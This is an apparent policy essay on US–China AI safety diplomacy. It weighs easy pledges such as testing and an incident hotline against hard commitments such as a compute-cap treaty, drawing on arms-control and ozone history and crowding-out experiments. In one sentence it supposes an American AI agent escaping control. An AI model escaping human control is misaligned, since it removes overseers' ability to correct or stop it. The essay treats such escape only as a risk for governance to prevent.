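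In China, the main benefit of a promise may be that it gives officials permission to act. Once Xi has accepted it, a regulator can ask a company for an incident report, or a diplomat can answer a question, without fear of having gone too far. But the leadership can withdraw its permission as quickly as it gave it, and no court or parliament is likely to object.

### A standard for naming a breach

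In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could ask in March 1980 whether it was violating the treaty, which was harder to dismiss than a complaint about a dangerous laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military had been responsible.

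The convention helped the Americans ask the right question, but it had no inspectors and couldn't ensure an honest answer or stop the programme. The accusation was still specific enough for scientists to investigate, and they eventually showed that the official story was false.

Most of the AI promises are too vague to support an accusation like that. No government can clearly break a promise to "exchange views". A promise with a date is easier to check, though even the November exchange left room for argument. If both countries promised that their developers would publish a list of the dangers they had tested for with every major release, anyone could see when a list was missing. By Concordia's figures, half of the leading Chinese developers would have fallen short of that standard.

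A clearer standard also makes it easier for each country to publicly accuse the other of breaking it. American agencies have already accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing may suspect that Washington wants a testing pledge mainly as grounds for more accusations. It would help if both sides agreed to raise a suspected breach in private first, provided the accuser could still go public later.

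### Working habits between officials

The regular talks that Kelly and colleagues recommend take time to produce results. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of explosions. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. The measurements helped get a stalled testing treaty through the Senate in 1990. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of the same scientists worked together to keep Russian nuclear material safe, which nobody had planned in 1988.

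Experts outside government can build similar contacts. Thorbecke reports that Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial meetings on AI since 2023. Participants can speak more freely than diplomats, and they may later advise or join their governments.

But personal contacts can be lost when officials change jobs, and Beijing has suspended talks to show displeasure. The AI talks also moved from diplomats to trade negotiators between 2024 and 2026, so the Geneva delegations probably lost much of whatever familiarity they had built up. A pledge to meet on fixed dates at least makes it more awkward to let contact lapse.

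### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He doubts that the two countries can reach binding, enforceable agreements now. Instead, each should make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. Most of the important decisions would then be domestic, and talks would help by spreading good methods and letting each side see what the other is doing.

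This second purpose matters because American and Chinese leaders who know nothing about each other's tests will assume that there are none, and each side can then use the other's supposed recklessness to justify cutting its own tests. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, turn this idea into a plan for the Dialogue. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would trade one safety measure for another. They might discuss red lines and limits on releases, but only after rebuilding some trust.

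MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this with two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants a way to manage crises, with red lines on things like cyber operations and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals went beyond what the next phase of talks could achieve. By the end of September the governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but they have published no red lines to go with it.

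The Brookings plan fits testing well, because neither country needs anything from the other to start. It fits an incident channel less well, because the two governments must first negotiate who answers the line and what form messages take, even if neither sacrifices anything. Whether modest talks also make McGuire's stronger agreements less likely is a separate question.

### What Beijing wants from a promise

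After the September summit, China described the Dialogue as an "important pathway", The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported on 28 September. Other Chinese statements are more guarded. Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

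Xi expressed both attitudes in one speech in July. He called for AI to remain under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. The US has justified its chip controls on grounds of national security, so a Chinese official has some reason to worry that the US will use AI safety in the same way.

Beijing also cares about who writes the rules. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and supports two United Nations initiatives on AI. Drafting a promise jointly with the United States gives China recognition as an equal, which it can't get by testing models at home. In May, Bessent hoped to spread American practices to the rest of the world, which was at odds with treating China as an equal. By November he sounded more accommodating. ChinaTechNews quotes him as wanting to show how two nations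 can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

Not every Chinese expert thinks trust has to come before the incident channel. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the channel can come first, a view that is close to Sheehan's and requires Beijing to believe very little about American motives.

Beijing learns as little from American promises as Washington does from Chinese ones. American companies would test their models without a promise, and Washington was tightening its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Loosening those controls would reassure China far more, because a government determined to hold China back would not agree to it.

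As a cheaper signal, Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to repair flaws in open-source software used worldwide. This comes close to a no-regret measure because it would protect American companies. But it would also close holes that American spies might have used against China, so a government interested only in its advantage over China would be slower to do it.

### When one side asks for payment

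Beijing could refuse to sign even an easy pledge unless Washington loosened its chip controls. It could easily raise this demand because the same negotiators handle trade and AI. Bessent has also said he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", which sounds more like an exchange than parallel action.

A country shouldn't concede much for something its rival will probably do anyway. In the earlier illustration, Chinese testing was worth 4 to the United States. Suppose Washington would lose 3 by making a concession on chips in return. If there is an 80 per cent chance that China would test its models anyway, the deal adds only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in expected benefit, plus whatever the signature is worth. Leaving the signature aside, the deal makes sense only if the chance that China would test anyway is below 25 per cent.

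Trading chips for Beijing's promise to test would also give it a reason to hold back the next sensible step until Washington offered something for that too. Sheehan adds that safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed, because the problem keeps changing and needs people who want to solve it. A company that tests only to satisfy a trade deal will run the easiest tests the deal allows, and American officials will have trouble telling them from serious ones. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away from the talks if looser export controls are all that Chinese officials want.

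A Chinese negotiator could reply that chips and safety aren't separate, since thorough testing takes computing power that American export controls make scarce. This argument has some merit for smaller Chinese laboratories, but a developer with enough computing power to train a leading model usually has enough to test it.

Washington might also want something in return. It might, for example, share its testing methods only if China stopped releasing powerful open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see this as a hidden way to limit its competitiveness, since Chinese companies have built their strategy around such models. MacCarthy and Schonander would use the talks to discuss how to make open-weight models safer, and would leave out chip sales and demands to abandon open release. McGuire wants tighter chip controls than they do, but he also wants to keep the controls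 out of the talks.

Brundage and Werner, who are more hopeful about bargaining, wrote in April 2025 that Trump's taste for deals based on shared interests might make an AI agreement with China easier to reach. Their case is stronger for hard commitments than for testing. Hard commitments require each side to give something up, so they may need compensation. But a country that refuses to test puts its own people at risk, so its threat to refuse is hard to believe.

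A threat to stop talking is more believable than a threat to stop work that serves a country's own interests. When Beijing cut off several military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also suspended climate talks with Washington, though both countries wanted to limit global warming. China still installed a record 87 gigawatts of solar power that year, which it had its own reasons to do. Chinese companies could likewise keep testing their AI models while Beijing stops answering the incident line.

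Beijing gave no public sign in November that it had made AI talks conditional on chips. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks three days after Washington tightened its controls, though Beijing could have been holding back in less visible ways. If Beijing does demand concessions on chips, Washington can refuse and still test its models, staff its end of the hotline and send a warning when an American AI agent escapes control.

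## Whether easy pledges crowd out harder ones

Tests, hotlines and warnings do not limit how powerful an AI system either country can train. Anyone who thinks the training itself is the main danger will want a harder commitment too, and has reason to fear *crowding out*, in which an easy measure makes governments less likely to adopt a harder one.

### The hard commitments at stake

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks developers are not on track to learn how to control an AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros)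 and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover any new model trained with that much computation.

Inspectors would also monitor the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of operations. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would give up the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

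The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is much milder. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They wanted these tools to be available before anyone had to decide whether to use them.

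*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable but supports a law that would slow companies down. The law would do this mainly through a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

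Making researchers wait 60 or 14 days before using a new AI model would gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in a published model of how AI could speed up its own development. The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI, in the older sense of the word) by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

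If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and Chinese companies kept going during a delay, 126 days would use up roughly two thirds of that lead and 37 days about a fifth. The longer delay is therefore a hard commitment for the United States, while the shorter one is closer to something a leading country could do alone.

### Three ways to displace a harder measure

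Negotiators have little time because the same officials run the tariff talks, so an easy pledge could use up time they need for a harder one. For example, they might spend a year on the layout of a warning form instead of on how to count chips.

But this does harm only if they would otherwise have worked on a cap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September 2026, more than two weeks before the Washington summit: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Washington had rejected a pause before it agreed to the incident channel, so the channel can't have displaced one.

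Public pressure could also fade. Voters who hear that two presidents have dealt with AI may turn to other worries, and a senator who receives fewer letters about it has less reason to support a difficult treaty.

Leaders could also use an easy pledge as an excuse, even if voters remain worried. A president who doesn't want a cap can answer questions about one by pointing to a signed agreement on AI safety. A company can do the same, keeping a promise of short waits while its overall pace rises. In early November, before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

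In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if an uncontrollable AI is six model generations away, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. He thinks Amodei should accept longer delays without waiting for competitors. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" and asks for a law that goes further, so he is at least not using it to argue that the problem is solved.

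How much crowding out a country should tolerate depends on what the harder measure is worth. On the invented scale from earlier, a cap that both sides keep is worth 9 points to the United States, and a Chinese promise to test adds about 0.8, because China would probably test anyway. Accepting the promise is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of such a cap by more than about 9 percentage points. While officials like Bessent are in charge, that chance is probably already below 9 per cent, so the promise couldn't lower it by that much.

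Someone who thinks an unrestricted race could end in human extinction would value the cap far more. If the cap is worth 900 points to them, the promise becomes a bad deal once it lowers the chance of a cap by a tenth of a percentage point. So two people who agree on how crowding out works can still disagree about whether to sign.

### What good compliance proves

If both countries keep their easy pledges for several years, officials may conclude that the rivals can trust each other with harder ones. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against this kind of reasoning in the article "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?".

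Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. The Chayeses thought that most breaches came from vague wording or a lack of money and skill, so they saw little need for penalties. Downs and his co-authors replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The important thing about a treaty is its *depth*, meaning how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty gives them more reason to cheat, so it usually needs stronger enforcement.

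Suppose American companies already test 90 of every 100 new models. A pledge to test 90 would have perfect compliance and change nothing. If the United States instead pledges that all 100 will be tested and the companies test only 96, it has broken its pledge, but six more models have been tested. Compliance rates alone would make the useless pledge look better.

A good record on testing and hotlines would be weak evidence that Washington and Beijing could keep a training cap without inspectors. It could even do harm if negotiators took it as a reason to leave the inspectors out.

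The Chayeses replied that treaties are processes in which governments report to each other, explain their failures and gradually change what they consider acceptable. On this view, a treaty's depth at signing is a poor guide to its depth ten years later. Downs and his co-authors were right about what compliance rates can prove, but their argument doesn't show whether shallow agreements tend to deepen or stay shallow.

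### Experiments on easy and hard measures

The clearest evidence that easy measures can reduce support for harder ones comes from climate policy. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether a cheap "nudge" made people less willing to accept a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The nudge automatically enrolled households in renewable electricity and let them opt out.

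In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only choose whether to introduce the tax, while the other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later experiments changed the description of the tax, replaced the green nudge with one for pensions, or asked about the nudge before the tax.

| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support with a nudge on offer, or asked about first |
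|---|---|---|
| First online sample | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, costs stressed, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| New sample, costs stressed, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Online sample, order of questions changed | 61% | 43% |
| Public-policy graduates, order changed | 76% | 59% |

The two drops in the repeat were small enough that chance could explain them, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The average effect across the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once. The public-policy graduates showed the effect too, although more than half of them had held jobs that influenced policy.

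The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. Explaining that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly brought support for the tax back up to 72 per cent, and explaining that the revenue could reduce other taxes brought it to 73 per cent. Neither explanation reduced support for the nudge.

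Promises by companies can have a similar effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less eager for strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If the same is true of countries, a testing pledge signed by both the United States and China could weaken demand for a cap more than American testing alone would.

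In a related experiment with American legislators, some received constituent messages that mentioned activists pressuring companies directly. Republicans who read those messages were less likely to say they would act, and legislators of both parties were less likely to engage with the constituent. Companies may take advantage of such reactions. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper on activists, companies and regulators, finds that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay.

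*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies in which news that companies had voluntarily changed their practices could increase support for legislation requiring those practices, depending on people's political views. People may take the news as a sign that the issue needs regulation. For AI, where many voters have no settled opinion about what governments should do, voluntary action could plausibly increase or reduce support for a law.

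Participants in these experiments chose between imaginary policies in a few minutes, whereas diplomatic negotiations take years, and a serious accident could change everyone's mind halfway through. A president's worry that China will cheat on a training cap differs from a person's worry about fuel bills under a carbon tax. The experiments also can't show how Xi would react, because he doesn't need public support to sign an agreement the way an American president does.

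They are most useful for judging what would happen in the Senate. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, and a drop of ten or fifteen points in public support could lose it several. The incident channel and the White House Accord don't seem to have caused such a drop so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll published in early December, more than two months after both, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

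### The Test Ban and the ozone layer

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best historical case for worrying that easy pledges crowd out harder ones. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, but the talks stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept only two or three. So the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating without inspections, and left underground testing legal.

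Much of what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required was in each country's own interest. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over the countries that ran them, and parents had learned that some of it was ending up in their children's teeth. The military could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and President Kennedy promised senators an active programme of these to win their support.

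Fallout and protests declined after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. Governments didn't finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

It is much harder to say whether the 1963 partial test ban delayed a full one. The treaty removed the most visible harm of testing, which had brought many people into the campaign against it. But the dispute over inspections was a real obstacle to a full ban, and without the treaty the superpowers might have kept testing in the atmosphere. Even if the treaty did delay a full ban, the public health benefits alone would have justified it.

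In the ozone agreements, an easy pledge did not crowd out a harder one. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The convention committed them to research and data exchange but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the layer. A country could therefore keep its promise and lose almost nothing, even if no other country kept theirs.

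Two and a half years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end that consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The Vienna negotiators had prepared for a harder agreement. They asked the United Nations Environment Programme to organise talks on a protocol and aimed to finish it in 1987. The resulting Montreal Protocol in turn required experts to review the evidence at least every four years. Other developments also helped. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring, and chemical companies were developing substitutes.

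The harder agreement, the Montreal Protocol, was also less costly than it looked. American estimates suggested that cutting CFCs would bring the United States health benefits far greater than the cost, even if it acted alone. Montreal was therefore probably a no-regret pledge, worth keeping whatever other countries did. The ozone case shows that an easy agreement can lead to a stricter one, but it isn't evidence that governments will then accept something they would regret doing alone, such as a training cap.

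What the public could see after each agreement may matter as much as the wording. The Test Ban dealt with the fallout that had frightened people, but the arms race continued through underground tests, which were out of sight. The Vienna Convention did nothing about the damage to the ozone layer, and the public could see it getting worse.

The AI pledges resemble the Test Ban in this respect. Safeguards and tests should prevent some of the attacks and accidents that would frighten voters, while developers train larger models in data centres that few people see. With an incident channel, people will learn about more accidents if governments publish the warnings they exchange, and fewer if governments keep them private.

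### Voluntary AI promises that became law

Companies' voluntary AI commitments have so far come before legal requirements and have not prevented them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so those that had done this voluntarily can no longer quietly stop.

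The companies' frameworks may also have limited what the law required. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. SB 53 is closer to what leading companies were already doing. The frameworks made a law easier to write and easier for the industry to accept, but they didn't necessarily make a strict law more likely.

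In Europe, the order of events is weaker evidence of cause. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first company framework. Lawmakers later added duties for the most powerful general models, and the July 2025 code of practice, which explains how to meet them, has a lot in common with the companies' frameworks. The voluntary work probably affected the details of Europe's rules more than the decision to have them.

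The latest American proposals are stronger evidence against crowding out. In early December 2026, two months after six companies signed the White House Accord, three serious bills on the most advanced AI were before Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

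| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside companies | could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | requires approval before a release |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | sets no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let officials hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". That is a hard domestic commitment, since American companies would have to obey it whatever Chinese companies did. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor. Congress may pass none of these bills, but the Accord clearly didn't stop lawmakers from proposing them. Amodei also kept asking for legislation while welcoming, in a footnote, the incident channel with China.

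### The fear that easy pledges will grow

Some opponents of limits on AI worry that easy pledges will lead to harder ones. The R Street Institute, which accepts hotlines and regular talks, advised Washington before one of the Trump–Xi summits to talk but sign nothing. It warned that officials who want something to announce at a summit could drift from dialogue into binding limits, and that a country that honours them would lose ground to one that doesn't.

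R Street's first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five naval powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. By then, it argues, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that their rival no longer accepted. The example is a fair warning about hard commitments, but it explains less well what held the American navy back, because for much of the period Congress hadn't paid for all the ships the treaties allowed.

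The second example, the Biological Weapons Convention, doesn't support R Street's argument nearly as well. The Soviet Union cheated, but the United States lost little by complying because Nixon had already given up the weapons.

R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, so nobody could tell an honest research programme from a dishonest one. Scher and colleagues would count training operations and the chips that perform them, which is possible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But they admit that better methods keep raising what a developer can do with a given number of operations. A limit on operations would therefore have to keep falling to have the same effect, as a tonnage limit would if shipbuilders could fit more guns on every ton each year.

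Easy pledges can grow into harder ones, as R Street describes. A CFC manufacturer that saw the Vienna Convention as the start of a ban would have been right. Anyone who supports a training cap and finds R Street convincing should want Washington to sign easy pledges, because they would make a cap more likely.

The talks are weak evidence for either fear. By early December 2026, they had produced only a few loosely worded promises, and no limit on AI capabilities appeared close. The outcome will probably depend on what the two governments write into the pledges and on whether something frightening happens in the meantime.

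### Leaving room for a harder commitment

The simplest precaution is for governments to say plainly what an easy pledge leaves out, for example by including the sentence "This agreement does not limit how powerful AI models may become". In the carbon-tax experiments, information of this kind restored support for the harder measure without reducing support for the easy one. Presidents rarely point out the gaps in their own achievements, though, so members of Congress and journalists may have to do it.

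A dated next step is more useful than a statement of ambition. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments said they sought to end all nuclear tests "for all time" but set no deadline, whereas the Vienna negotiators named a year. An AI agreement might similarly require technical officials from both countries to report by November 2027 on whether inspectors could reliably detect a training run above a certain size.

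Negotiators can also attach a consequence to a test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause certain research and development if its model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause too. A country can easily test models alone, but under this proposal a failed test would lead to a pause that depends on others. This makes the pledge much harder to sign, because nobody knows in advance how often models will fail or whether a Chinese laboratory would admit a failure.

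Research on verification avoids that difficulty. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for verification tools, and MIRI's draft includes a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. American and Chinese engineers could test ways of counting chips and checking training records on a few machines that contain no secrets. American and Soviet scientists ran a similar joint trial for nuclear tests in 1988. Neither country would have to slow down. If they later wanted a cap, they would already know which methods worked, so the easy pledge would have saved negotiators time.

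Stating a next step makes an agreement politically harder to accept. An official who agrees with R Street will see a clause about future limits as a reason to reject the whole agreement, including the hotline. Negotiators can reduce this opposition by agreeing on when to consider a next step and what to discuss, without committing to an outcome. At a review in 2027, the two countries could discuss what they have learned from their tests and incident warnings, and whether any further step is worth taking. Either government could still refuse, but it would have to do so on a known date, after reviewing the evidence.
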